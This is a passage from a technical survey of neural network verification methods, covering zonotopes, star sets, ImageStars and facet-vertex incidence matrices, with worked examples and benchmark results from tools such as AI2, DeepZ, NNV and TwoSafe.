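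On a convolutional MNIST network, zonotopes proved 80% of the properties with δ at 0.025 and 0.045, and intervals proved none of them. On the largest fully connected MNIST network, with 9 layers of 200 neurons, intervals proved 11 of the 60 properties, single zonotopes 43 and lists of up to 64 zonotopes 45. The paper also claims that lists of 64 did better than single zonotopes at four values of δ, which would put the lists' total at 47 or more. The advantage of zonotopes over intervals was smaller on the CIFAR-10 network of the same size, where single zonotopes proved 35 properties and intervals 25. General polyhedra took several days even on the smallest networks.

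Reluplex performed well on networks of up to 600 neurons with a one-hour limit per property. On a network with 6 layers of 200 neurons, it proved 3 of the 60 properties, while AI2 proved 57 using lists of 64 zonotopes. On the 9-layer network, Reluplex proved none, although it found counterexamples to some, which AI2's over-approximation cannot do by itself. AI2 also took under an hour per property on a convolutional network with 53,000 neurons, a type of network Reluplex did not support.

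Gehr and colleagues also used zonotopes to compare defences against adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. A common attack moves the image in one direction, and the images along the way form a line segment, which is a zonotope with a single generator. For each of 20 images, they searched for the longest segment on which AI2 could prove that the classification stays the same. The average length was 0.026 for an undefended network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two defences, and 0.209 for a third, which trains the network on a stronger, multi-step version of the attack.

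Singh and colleagues also tested DeepZ on harder input sets, in which every pixel can change by up to ε, using the first 100 test images of each collection. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved as many properties as Fast-Lin, a method that bounds each neuron by linear functions, and was up to 2.5 times faster. AI2 was slower than both and proved markedly fewer properties. DeepZ took longer as ε grew, because a larger input set makes more neurons unstable, which adds generators.

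The headline results came from much larger networks:

| Images | Network | Hidden neurons | ε | Properties proved | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 |
| MNIST | convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 |
| MNIST | convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 |
| MNIST | convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 |
| MNIST | residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 |
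| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 |

All of these networks were trained with DiffAI, a method that uses over-approximations like these to make networks easier to certify. The percentages would therefore probably be much lower for ordinary networks of the same size.

DeepZ handles the rounding problem that Urban and Miné raised. It stores every coefficient as a small interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the final set also covers the results of floating-point computation.

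### Recent use

Tools that use zonotopes now usually combine them with other methods. PyRAT, the tool that Lemesle and colleagues describe, offers intervals, zonotopes, zonotopes with added constraints and a method based on linear bounds. It can combine these and split the problem when the first result is inconclusive. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verification tools, it came third in 2023 and second in 2024. Those placings reflect the whole combination, so they are weak evidence of how much the zonotopes contribute.

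In *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) take a zonotope example from the AI2 paper and propagate a probability distribution through it instead of a set. Their analysis describes average behaviour, so it can't prove that a property holds for every input.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, June 2026) is a more direct extension. AI2 and DeepZ test local robustness, which means that the classification stays the same near one particular image. Global robustness requires this near every possible input. No useful classifier satisfies that literally, because two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. The definition therefore includes the network's confidence, the largest probability it assigns to any class. The older, asymmetric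 version requires that if the network classifies x with confidence above a threshold τ, it puts every input within ε of x in the same class. Athavale and colleagues add a symmetric version, which applies only if the confidence is above τ for both inputs. For example, if the network classifies one image as a dog with 95% confidence and another within ε of it as a cat with 60% confidence, the pair violates the asymmetric property at τ = 0.8 but not the symmetric one.

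### Comparing two runs

Both versions concern pairs of inputs, so the analysis has to follow two runs of the network together. Using a separate zonotope for each run gives a loose bound. Suppose the two inputs in the running example differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. Each run needs its own error factors e3 and e4, so subtracting one output from the other doesn't cancel them. The difference in x1 contributes 0.1 and the four error terms contribute 4 × 0.375, which gives a bound of 1.6, although the outputs differ by at most 0.2.

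The differential zonotope method adds a third zonotope, which encloses the difference between the two runs at every layer. In an affine layer, the biases cancel and the weight matrix multiplies the difference. At a ReLU, the method bounds the change in the difference directly instead of subtracting two enlarged sets. Even a crude bound helps a great deal, because ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. In the running example, the two runs therefore differ by at most 0.15 at each hidden neuron and at most 0.3 at the output. VeryDiff, an earlier tool, used differential zonotopes to compare two different networks on the same input.

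With two different inputs, the initial zonotopes are harder to set up. If both runs share all their factors, the inputs are always equal. If they share none, the analysis loses the fact that the inputs are close. For an input with centre c and half-width r, Athavale and colleagues use

x = c + (r − ε/2)·e1 + (ε/2)·e2

x′ = c + (r − ε/2)·e1 + (ε/2)·e3.

The shared factor e1 sets a common point, and each run can move up to ε/2 away from it. They call this region a halo. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the formula produces exactly the pairs that lie within the input range and are at most ε apart.

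After the last layer, the tool solves an LP for each pair of different classes to check whether the two runs could confidently choose them. A confidence above τ means that the winning score exceeds every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), or about 2.2 for τ = 0.9, which is a linear condition. If the result is inconclusive, the tool halves the range of one factor and analyses both halves. Splitting the input box instead would be unsound, because it would miss pairs with one input on each side of the split.

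Athavale and colleagues tested their tool, TwoSafe, on four networks with a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory. The networks predict law students' exam success (7 hidden neurons), classify particles at CERN (80), give ACAS Xu advice (300) and recognise human activities from 561 sensor readings (500). A selection of the results:

| Network | ε | τ | Asymmetric property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
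| Law students | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved in 1.3 s | proved in 2.0 s |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved in 58 s |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved in 0.7 s | proved in 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved in 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved in 182 s | proved in 146 s |
| Activities | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved in 1.4 s | proved in 11 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample in 11 s |
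| Activities | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved in 11 s |

An earlier tool for global robustness succeeded only on the law-student network. On the others, it ran out of time or memory, or reported counterexamples that Athavale and colleagues judged spurious.

The activity network was the largest, but TwoSafe needed no splits for any of the properties it proved there, whereas the symmetric property for ACAS Xu took between 2,838 splits at τ = 0.99 and 168,798 at τ = 0.6. The activity network may have been easier to verify because its training penalised large weights. The ACAS Xu network is also deeper, with six hidden layers, so errors build up over more layers.

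The ACAS Xu result may hold trivially. A network satisfies either property if its confidence never exceeds τ, and ACAS Xu was the only one of the four for which TwoSafe's quick check found no input with enough confidence. The definition also treats the highest score as the network's choice, while ACAS Xu recommends the advisory with the lowest score. Unless the tool reverses the scores first, the proof concerns the network's least preferred advisory.

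## Splitting and relaxing with star sets

Zonotopes are hard to cut because their factors vary independently. A star set can constrain its factors with any list of linear inequalities, so it can represent every piece that exact analysis produces. It also allows a tighter over-approximation than a zonotope does. However, finding a neuron's bounds again requires solving linear programs (LPs).

### Centre, basis and predicate

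A star set, or star, has the form

{ c + V·a : C·a ≤ d }.

The vector c is the centre and the columns of V are the basis vectors. The entries of a are the predicate variables, which correspond to a zonotope's factors, and the inequalities C·a ≤ d are the predicate. If the predicate only restricts each variable to [−1, 1], the star is a zonotope. Every polytope in half-space form is also a star, with centre 0, the unit vectors as its basis and the polytope's inequalities as its predicate. Any bounded star can be rewritten as a constrained zonotope. Star sets come from the verification of large linear dynamical systems, and Tran and colleagues applied them to neural networks in a 2019 paper.

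An affine map changes only the centre and the basis:

W(c + V·a) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)·a.

A cut changes only the predicate. To keep the part of the star where h·x ≤ g, one substitutes x = c + V·a and gets a single new row,

(hV)·a ≤ g − h·c.

Affine maps are slow with half-space lists, as are half-space intersections with vertex lists. Both operations are fast with stars, because the program never works out the shape of the set. Finding out about its shape takes more computation. The upper bound of coordinate i is ci plus the maximum of Vi·a over the predicate, where Vi is row i of V, and finding that maximum is a linear program (LP). Checking whether the star is empty, or whether it contains a given point, takes another LP.

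### Exact analysis

In the running example, the input square is a star with centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a predicate whose four rows confine a1 and a2 to [−1, 1]. The first layer changes the basis vectors to (1, 1) and (1/2, −1/2) and leaves the predicate the same. Solving LPs gives both neurons the bounds −1.5 and 1.5, so both are unstable.

The algorithm takes the neurons one at a time. It first cuts along z1 = 0, which adds the row −a1 − a2/2 ≤ 0 to one copy of the star and a1 + a2/2 ≤ 0 to the other. In the second copy ReLU outputs 0, so the algorithm sets the first entry of the centre and of each basis vector to 0. It then treats z2 in the same way on both stars, which makes four:

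| Signs | Basis vectors after ReLU | Rows added to the predicate | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | (1, 1), (1/2, −1/2) | −a1 − a2/2 ≤ 0 and −a1 + a2/2 ≤ 0 | 2·a1 | [0, 2] |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | (1, 0), (1/2, 0) | −a1 − a2/2 ≤ 0 and a1 − a2/2 ≤ 0 | a1 + a2/2 | [0, 1] |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | (0, 1), (0, −1/2) | a1 + a2/2 ≤ 0 and −a1 + a2/2 ≤ 0 | a1 − a2/2 | [0, 1] |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (0, 0) | a1 + a2/2 ≤ 0 and a1 − a2/2 ≤ 0 | 0 | {0} |

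The union of the four ranges is [0, 2], so y never reaches 2.45 and the network is safe.

In half-space form, flattening the piece represented by the second star required eliminating a variable by comparing six pairs of inequalities. In star form, the rows that limit z2 stay in the predicate, and two LPs find the ends of the segment, 0 and 1.

The published algorithm computes the bounds of all neurons in a layer before it makes the first cut. An early cut can make a later neuron stable on one of the pieces, and cutting that piece at the later neuron then leaves an empty star, which an LP can detect. With two inputs and two neurons, this happens only if the neurons' lines are parallel or cross outside the set. With three neurons it must happen, since three lines make at most seven regions.

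Each star stays small because a cut adds one row and no variables. For ACAS Xu, a star has at most 5 variables and 310 rows. The number of stars is also far below the worst case of 2^300. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) reports between 542 and 13,143 stars for property 4 on 13 of the networks.

### Recovering the unsafe inputs

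All the stars in the analysis share the input star's predicate variables, so a constraint on the output also restricts the input. To find the unsafe inputs, one adds the inequalities of the unsafe region to an output star's predicate. If the result isn't empty, the input star's centre and basis, together with this longer predicate, describe all the unsafe inputs that lead to that output star. The union of these sets over all output stars contains every unsafe input.

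With the limit lowered to 1.8, only the first of the four stars reaches the unsafe region. The new row is −2·a1 ≤ −1.8, or a1 ≥ 0.9. Because a1 is x1 in the input star, this is the same strip as in the first section.

Tran and colleagues did the same for ACAS Xu network 2-8. They had already proved property 3 for it, using a reachable set of 421 stars, so they made up a property that the network would violate. They defined an output as unsafe if the score for "clear of conflict" was at least 15.8 and the score for "strong right" was at most 15.09. The inputs were the same, so they could reuse the reachable set. Of the 421 stars, 60 reached the unsafe region, and constructing the complete set of unsafe inputs took about a second. Tran and colleagues point out that random simulation can easily find one unsafe input, but finding all of them is hard. They suggest using the full set to generate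 training examples that make the network more robust.

### One star for the whole network

Stars also allow an over-approximation with a single set. For an unstable neuron, the method adds a new predicate variable that stands for the neuron's output y, and confines it with three inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Plotted against z, the constraints enclose the triangle around the graph of ReLU, and DeepZ's parallelogram has twice the area of this triangle. Stable neurons need no new variable.

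To write the inequalities as predicate rows, call the new variable a′ and substitute z = ci + Vi·a. The first two become

−a′ ≤ 0 and Vi·a − a′ ≤ −ci.

The third becomes a′ ≤ u(ci + Vi·a − l)/(u − l), and moving the term with a to the left gives

−(u/(u − l))·Vi·a + a′ ≤ u(ci − l)/(u − l).

Finally, the method sets row i of the centre and of the old basis vectors to 0 and adds the unit vector ei as the basis vector of a′, so that coordinate i equals a′.

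The algorithm printed in the 2019 paper has an error in the third row. Its right-hand side is u·l·(1 − ci)/(u − l), which doesn't follow from the rule. In the running example ci is 0, so the correct value is 0.75 and the printed one is −0.75. The printed row would require a′ ≤ z/2 − 0.75. Together with a′ ≥ 0, this leaves only z = 1.5 and a′ = 0, which violates a′ ≥ z, so the star would be empty. Since an empty star overlaps no unsafe region, a program using the printed row would report every property as proved. The paper's experiments presumably used the correct row, since their results look nothing like that. Antal and colleagues restate the three inequalities correctly.

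With the right rows, the new variables in the running example satisfy

- a3 ≥ 0, a3 ≥ a1 + a2/2 and a3 ≤ a1/2 + a2/4 + 0.75
- a4 ≥ 0, a4 ≥ a1 − a2/2 and a4 ≤ a1/2 − a2/4 + 0.75

and the output is y = a3 + a4. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ a1 + 1.5, so y is at most 2.5. The range is [0, 2.5], which still doesn't prove the property.

The upper bound is the same as the zonotope's because the top edge of the triangle lies on the top edge of the parallelogram. The triangle only removes points below the graph, which raises the lower bound from −1 to 0. The maximum of 2.5 occurs at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where both neurons output 1 but the star allows 1.25 for each.

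The difference is easier to see in the plane of the two hidden outputs. The exact set is the pentagon from the second section, with area 1.5, while the star has area 2 and the zonotope 3.81. The star's extra area comes from relaxing each neuron separately, not from replacing many sets with one convex set, since the pentagon is already convex. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation for a single neuron. Methods that relax several neurons together can be tighter, but Antal and colleagues note that they often need exponentially many constraints.

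DeepPoly, published in 2019 by several of DeepZ's developers, lies between the two. It keeps the upper edge of the triangle but only one of the two lower edges, so its bounds take less computation. Suppose a network subtracts z1 from ReLU(z1), as a residual connection might. The true difference is never negative. The star gives a lower bound of 0 because it includes the row y ≥ z. The zonotope gives −0.75, and DeepPoly gives −1.5 if it keeps y ≥ 0. If DeepPoly keeps y ≥ z instead, its bounds on the difference are exact, but its lower bound on ReLU(z1) itself is −1.5.

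Each unstable neuron adds one variable and three rows. An ACAS Xu star can therefore grow to 305 variables and 910 rows, whereas exact analysis produces many stars with 5 variables each. In Antal and colleagues' tests of property 4, the single star ended with 33 to 102 variables, so the method relaxed 28 to 97 of the 300 neurons. The LPs grow with each layer because they contain the variables from all earlier layers.

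### Skipping linear programs

Many of these LPs are unnecessary. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a MATLAB tool that first uses interval arithmetic to estimate each neuron's bounds from the ranges of the predicate variables, ignoring the other rows of the predicate. These bounds always contain the neuron's true range, so if they show that the neuron is stable, no LP is needed.

In the running example, a3 and a4 both lie in [0, 1.5], so the estimate for the output is [0, 3], while the LPs give [0, 2.5].

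A relaxed star keeps some of the estimates even for neurons that may be unstable. The user chooses what share of the LPs to skip. One variant solves the remaining LPs for the neurons with the widest estimated ranges, and another for those with the largest triangles. The result is sound because a wider interval gives a triangle that contains the original one. A relaxed star therefore contains the ordinary single star, which contains the exact reachable set.

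How much precision this loses depends heavily on the problem. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on 20 ACAS Xu problems for each of properties 3 and 4, with a limit of 900 seconds per problem. Their relaxed star skipped half the LPs.

| Method | Property 3: proved | Timeouts | Mean time (s) | Property 4: proved | Timeouts | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
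| Exact stars | 8 | 9 | 58.2 | 9 | 8 | 84.0 |
| Single star | 10 | 0 | 0.69 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Relaxed star | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

The mean times evidently leave out the timeouts. Relaxing the star by skipping half the LPs cut the time by more than half but lost 17 of the 19 proofs. On 50 problems with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the relaxed star proved the same 32 properties as the single star, in 0.08 seconds on average instead of 0.14.

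### The tests of 2019 and 2020

Tran and colleagues compared their two star methods with Reluplex, DeepPoly and zonotopes on 17 ACAS Xu cases, all of them safe. The single star proved 16, DeepPoly 6 and the zonotope 5. A few of the cases:

| Property | Network | Reluplex (s) | Exact stars, 90 cores (s) | Single star, 1 core (s) | Single star | DeepPoly | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
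| 1 | 1-1 | 5,986 | 1,481 | 13.8 | proved | proved | proved |
| 2 | 1-3 | 1,102 | 77.3 | 6.0 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 2 | 5-1 | 1,097 | 17.8 | 5.8 | proved | unknown | unknown |
| 3 | 2-8 | 653 | 31.0 | 7.5 | proved | proved | proved |
| 3 | 3-7 | 357 | 14.0 | 6.0 | proved | proved | unknown |
| 3 | 5-7 | 42 | 7.7 | 5.5 | proved | proved | proved |

The zonotope took about 0.1 seconds or less in every case.

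Exact stars were on average 18.9 times faster than Reluplex, but they ran on 90 cores and Reluplex on one. For property 3 on network 2-8, exact stars took 790 seconds on one core, while Reluplex took 653. Ten cores reduced the time for exact stars to 80 seconds, which is almost ideal scaling, as expected when the stars don't depend on one another. Ninety cores reduced it to 31 seconds, about 25 times faster than one core. If the other cases scaled similarly, the advantage over Reluplex came entirely from parallel computing. The single-star method was on average 118 times faster than Reluplex while running on one core, but it is incomplete.

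The comparison with DeepPoly and zonotopes also needs some caution, because Tran and colleagues reimplemented both in their own tool. The original DeepPoly computes bounds by substituting inequalities backwards through the layers, but the 2019 paper describes its version as solving LPs, so the time of about 6 seconds is weak evidence of the original's speed.

Katz and colleagues found violations of property 2 on all but one of the 36 networks it covers, yet the 2019 table lists it as safe on four of those networks. Both results can't be right for the same input set, so the 2019 tests presumably used a smaller one. The running times also suggest this. Exact stars took between 18 and 77 seconds for property 2 in 2019, whereas Antal and colleagues, with their own C++ implementation and 8 threads, needed more than 12 hours on average. This doesn't affect the ranking of the methods, which all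 had to solve the same cases, but those cases were probably easier than the benchmark as Katz and colleagues defined it.

In the other test, Tran and colleagues took one MNIST image of a 1, let every pixel change by up to δ, and searched for the largest δ at which each method could still prove that the network recognised the digit.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotope | DeepPoly | Single star | Exact stars |
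|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.00248 | 0.00255 | 0.00269 | 0.0036 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0046 | 0.0051 | 0.0055 | timeout |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0049 | 0.0053 | timeout |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | timeout |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | timeout |

The single star was better on the networks with several hidden layers. There was no difference with one hidden layer, because errors have no later layer to build up in. The search was only accurate to 0.0001 on the larger networks. On the smallest network, the provable range with the single star was about three quarters of the exact value. Exact analysis was possible there even though all 784 pixels varied, because a star doesn't list vertices.

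A year later, Tran, Yang and colleagues ran properties 3 and 4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks with four cores. Exact stars decided every case, finding 42 networks safe and 3 unsafe for each property. The single star proved 29 of the 42 safe cases for property 3 and 32 for property 4. Their versions of the other methods did much worse. Zonotopes proved 2 and 1, and DeepPoly 10 and 0. (The paper's text has 19 instead of 10, but the table adds up only with 10.)

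| Method | Total time, property 3 (s) | Total time, property 4 (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 28,454 | 11,880 |
| Exact stars | 1,371 | 470 |
| ReluVal | 416 | 27 |
| Single star | 52 | 19 |

ReluVal, which repeatedly halves the input set and bounds each part with symbolic intervals, also decided every case. It was about 3 times faster than exact stars on property 3 and 17 times faster on property 4, so exact stars were not the fastest complete method for these properties even in 2020, but they do return the reachable set itself. Their total of 1,371 seconds for 45 networks is hard to reconcile with the 9 timeouts in the 2026 test of property 3, which used a newer processor. The two tests may have used different input sets or numbers of cores per problem.

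### Networks in a control loop

A controller acts on a physical system, whose new state becomes the controller's next input. If the analysis stores the state and the control signal in separate sets, it loses the dependence between them at every step, and the error grows with time. Stars can describe both with the same predicate variables, which preserves the dependence as long as the physical system is linear.

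Tran, Yang and colleagues tried this on a cruise controller with 5 layers of 20 neurons. The car in front brakes suddenly, and they tracked the distance between the cars for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. With a linear model of the cars, they used the single-star method to prove that the distance stayed safe if the front car's initial speed was high enough, but the system was unsafe below 27 metres per second. They then added a small friction term, which made the model nonlinear, and the system was unsafe at every initial speed they tried. This surprised them, although the controller had been trained only on the linear model.

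### Images and pooling

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) replaces the vectors in a star with images. The centre of an ImageStar is an image, the basis is a set of images of the same size, and the predicate is unchanged. A greyscale image in which one pixel can vary by up to 2 has a single basis image, which is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere.

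Convolution is affine, so the method applies to the centre the layer with its bias, and to each basis image the layer without it. This gives the same set as flattening the images into vectors and multiplying by a large weight matrix, but avoids building that matrix. Average pooling and batch normalisation are also affine.

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of pixels, is not affine. Suppose the largest value in a block is either 4 + a or 3, with a between −2 and 2. Exact analysis splits the set at a = −1, where the two values are equal, and continues with two ImageStars. The number of ImageStars can grow faster than with ReLU, since each block can have as many candidates for the largest value as it has pixels.

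The over-approximation instead adds a variable b with

b ≥ 4 + a, b ≥ 3 and b ≤ 6.

The last inequality is looser than necessary. At a = −2 the true maximum is 3, but the inequality allows b to be as large as 6. The line through the end points, as in the ReLU triangle, would give b ≤ 4.5 + 0.75·a, which is 3 at a = −2 and 6 at a = 2. ImageStars use the constant bound, presumably because a block can have many candidates rather than two.

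Computing exact bounds is impractical for large images. A layer of size 224 × 224 × 32 has about 1.6 million values, and bounding them all would take about 10 hours by the paper's estimate, at 0.01 seconds per LP. The ImageStar method therefore estimates the bounds from the variable ranges first and solves LPs only where several pixels could still be the maximum. With this method, Tran, Bak and colleagues verified the robustness of VGG16 and VGG19, two image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters each. However, the input sets were small and came from known adversarial attacks, so the results don't cover every small change to an image.

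### Other activation functions and unbounded inputs

Exact analysis with stars works for any activation function made of straight pieces. Antal and colleagues worked out the rules for several of them:

- Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small factor γ. The negative star gets its coordinate scaled by γ instead of set to 0.
- Hard tanh cuts values off at a lower and an upper limit, so a star can split into three.
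- The unit step function jumps from one constant to another, which flattens both parts.

Their general rule for the over-approximation starts from the end points of the pieces that lie between l and u, and takes the convex hull of these points. The hull needs one new variable and at most 2n inequalities for a function with n pieces. For example, hard tanh with limits −1 and 1 on the interval [−1.5, 1.5] has the end points (−1.5, −1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (1.5, 1). Their hull is the parallelogram

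−1 ≤ y ≤ 1 and 0.8·z − 0.2 ≤ y ≤ 0.8·z + 0.2.

The same paper allows input sets that are unbounded in some directions. The exact algorithm stays the same. In the over-approximation, the upper edge of the ReLU triangle becomes y ≤ z − l if z has no upper bound, and y ≤ u if z has no lower bound. If z has neither bound, there is no upper edge.

The over-approximation then degrades quickly. Antal and colleagues removed the upper limit on the own aircraft's speed from property 4 and tested 13 networks. Exact analysis proved the new property for 7 of them. The single star proved it for none, although it had proved the original property for 7. A cut leaves only one of the two parts unbounded, but relaxation makes every new variable unbounded too, so nearly every neuron in later layers looks unstable. The single star also often took longer than exact analysis. It can still work on small networks,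 and it proved a property of a 20-neuron thermostat controller for all temperatures below 17 °C.

The single star can also fail on bounded inputs. On 16 problems with networks that keep a drone hovering, exact analysis proved 9 properties, failed to prove 3 and timed out on 4 after 48 hours. The single star proved none, although one of the properties it missed took exact analysis only 0.1 seconds.

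### Recent extensions

Tumlin and colleagues treat the newer kinds of star in NNV as one template. Each has a centre, a basis and a predicate, and only the type of the centre and basis changes. A VolumeStar holds videos or three-dimensional scans. It was used to prove a classifier for four-frame videos of digits robust to changes of up to 3/255 per pixel in 7 of 10 cases, in about 36 seconds each. More frames require more basis vectors, so memory soon limits the number of frames.

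*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) builds on the same definition of a star with the GraphStar, which holds the features of a graph's nodes and edges. Each node in a graph network combines the features of its neighbours. In common designs this operation is affine, so a star passes through it exactly and only the activation functions need splitting or relaxation. Tumlin and colleagues applied the method to networks that predict voltages in a 24-node model of a power grid.

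ModelStar lets the weights vary as well as the inputs. If a single input is fixed at x = 2 and a weight w lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the product is 1 + 0.2·a with a in [−1, 1], which is an ordinary star. If x varies too, the term w·x multiplies two variables and the method has to over-approximate. ModelStar can be used to check whether a network still works after its weights have been rounded to save memory. With weight errors of 0.2% in one layer of an MNIST network, about what rounding to 8 bits causes, it proved that 69 of 100 images kept their classification, compared with 13 for an earlier method. ModelStar doesn't model the rounding of the computation itself, so it doesn't fully verify the compressed network.

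For networks too large for these methods, NNV can estimate the output set from samples. It stores the result as a star, but the star can omit some outputs. In a test on an object detector, the guarantee held with 99.9% confidence: the output for a new random input would fall inside the set with probability at least 99.9%. This estimate is useful when no other method finishes, but it is not reachability analysis in the strict sense, because a rare input may produce an unsafe output outside the set.

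Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, use a star-based solver to explain classifications. For a picture of a stop sign, they look for pixels that can all change by up to ε without raising the network's score for "60 kph" above its score for "stop". They rank the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards "60 kph", then use binary search to find how far down the list the proof still holds. An image with 784 pixels needs only about 10 runs of the solver. Each run checks whether the lowest score for "stop" is above the highest score for "60 kph". Comparing the two intervals separately ignores the dependence between the scores. An LP that bounds their difference over the star would be more precise.

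NNV's documentation, *Set Representations*, recommends exact stars for feed-forward networks with few inputs and zonotopes for fast approximations. In competition, NNV first searches for a counterexample by simulation, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). If NNV finds none, it usually tries a relaxed star, then a tighter single star, and finally exact analysis, until it has a proof or runs out of time.

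NNV came fifth of 13 tools, its Python successor n2v eighth, and nnenum, another tool built on stars, eleventh. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds on a GPU and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck, which came second, uses stars as one of several techniques. The rankings are only a rough guide to the representations because they also depend on how many benchmarks a tool supports, and nnenum entered only 12 of the 30. But many of the benchmarks are large image networks, where solving LPs puts star-based tools at a disadvantage. Apart from its sampling method, NNV ran on CPUs.

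## Exact analysis with vertices and facet incidence

Star sets make maps and cuts easy, but finding a neuron's bounds can take two LPs because a star does not list its vertices. A vertex list gives the same bounds without a solver, but it is harder to cut because cutting requires knowing which vertices are joined by edges, and the list does not record this. In 2020 Yang and colleagues solved this problem by storing each polytope's faces along with its vertices. A year later they reduced the record of faces to a single table of zeros and ones.

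### Signs at the vertices

Because a linear function reaches its extremes at vertices, a neuron is unstable exactly when its pre-activation z is negative at one vertex and positive at another. Call the corners of the input square A = (1, 1), B = (1, −1), C = (−1, −1) and D = (−1, 1). The running example has these pre-activations at the corners:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
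| z2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Each row contains both signs, so both neurons are unstable.

The test adds almost no computation. If a piece with 32 vertices enters a layer of 50 neurons, the program checks the signs of 1,600 numbers, which it has to compute anyway because they are the coordinates of the vertices' images under the layer's affine map. With a star, the same layer could require solving 100 LPs.

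### Following a cut through the face lattice

A face of a polytope is its intersection with a hyperplane that has the whole polytope on one side. Vertices are faces of dimension 0, edges have dimension 1, and facets have one dimension less than the polytope. The face lattice lists all the faces, with the polytope at the top, and records which faces contain which others. A tetrahedron has 15 faces: 4 vertices, 6 edges, 4 triangles and the tetrahedron itself. An affine map changes the coordinates of the vertices but not which faces contain which others.

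*Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) explains the cut with a tetrahedron whose vertex 1 is on the positive side of a plane and whose vertices 2, 3 and 4 are on the negative side. The program first finds the edges with one end on each side, which are 1-2, 1-3 and 1-4. It then follows the stored links from these edges to the triangles that contain them, 1-2-3, 1-2-4 and 1-3-4, and from the triangles to the tetrahedron. The plane must meet all of these because it meets an edge of each.

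Each crossed face produces a new face of one dimension lower. The three edges produce three vertices, the three triangles produce three edges, and the tetrahedron produces a triangle. The new faces inherit their containments from the old ones. Edge 1-2 lies in triangle 1-2-3, so the new vertex on edge 1-2 lies on the new edge inside triangle 1-2-3. The program calculates only the coordinates of the new vertices and copies everything else.

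It then splits the old lattice into a positive and a negative part and attaches the new faces to both. The positive part is a smaller tetrahedron that includes vertex 1. The negative part is a polyhedron with 6 vertices, 9 edges and 5 facets.

The lattice can become large. A box with n inputs has 3^n faces, because on each face, each coordinate is fixed at its lower limit, fixed at its upper limit or left free. With 5 inputs, the box has 243 faces and 810 links between faces of neighbouring dimensions. With 10 inputs, it has 59,049 faces and 393,660 links.

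### The facet-vertex incidence matrix

Yang, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence*, keep only the facets and vertices of each polytope. The facet-vertex incidence matrix (FVIM) has one row per facet and one column per vertex, with a 1 where the vertex lies on the facet and a 0 otherwise. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, note that this matrix encodes the complete combinatorial structure. Every smaller face is the intersection of some facets, so its vertices are the columns with a 1 in all of those facets' rows. For a box, the matrix has 10 × 32 = 320 entries in 5 dimensions and 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 in 10 dimensions.

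The matrix of the input square is

| Facet | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 = −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The program finds edges by counting the facets that two vertices share. In d dimensions, the two ends of an edge share at least d − 1 facets. On a cube, the ends of an edge share two facets, the ends of a diagonal across one side share one, and opposite corners share none. The square is two-dimensional, so one shared facet is enough. A and D share x2 = 1, and B and C share x2 = −1, so both pairs are edges. A and C share no facet, and neither do B and D, so those pairs are diagonals.

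With a bare vertex list, halving a ten-dimensional cube produced 262,144 candidate points, one per vertex pair, and each needed an LP. The incidence matrix doesn't reduce the number of pairs, but checking a pair only requires comparing two columns of 20 entries. The 512 pairs that share nine facets are the edges that the cut crosses.

### The first cut

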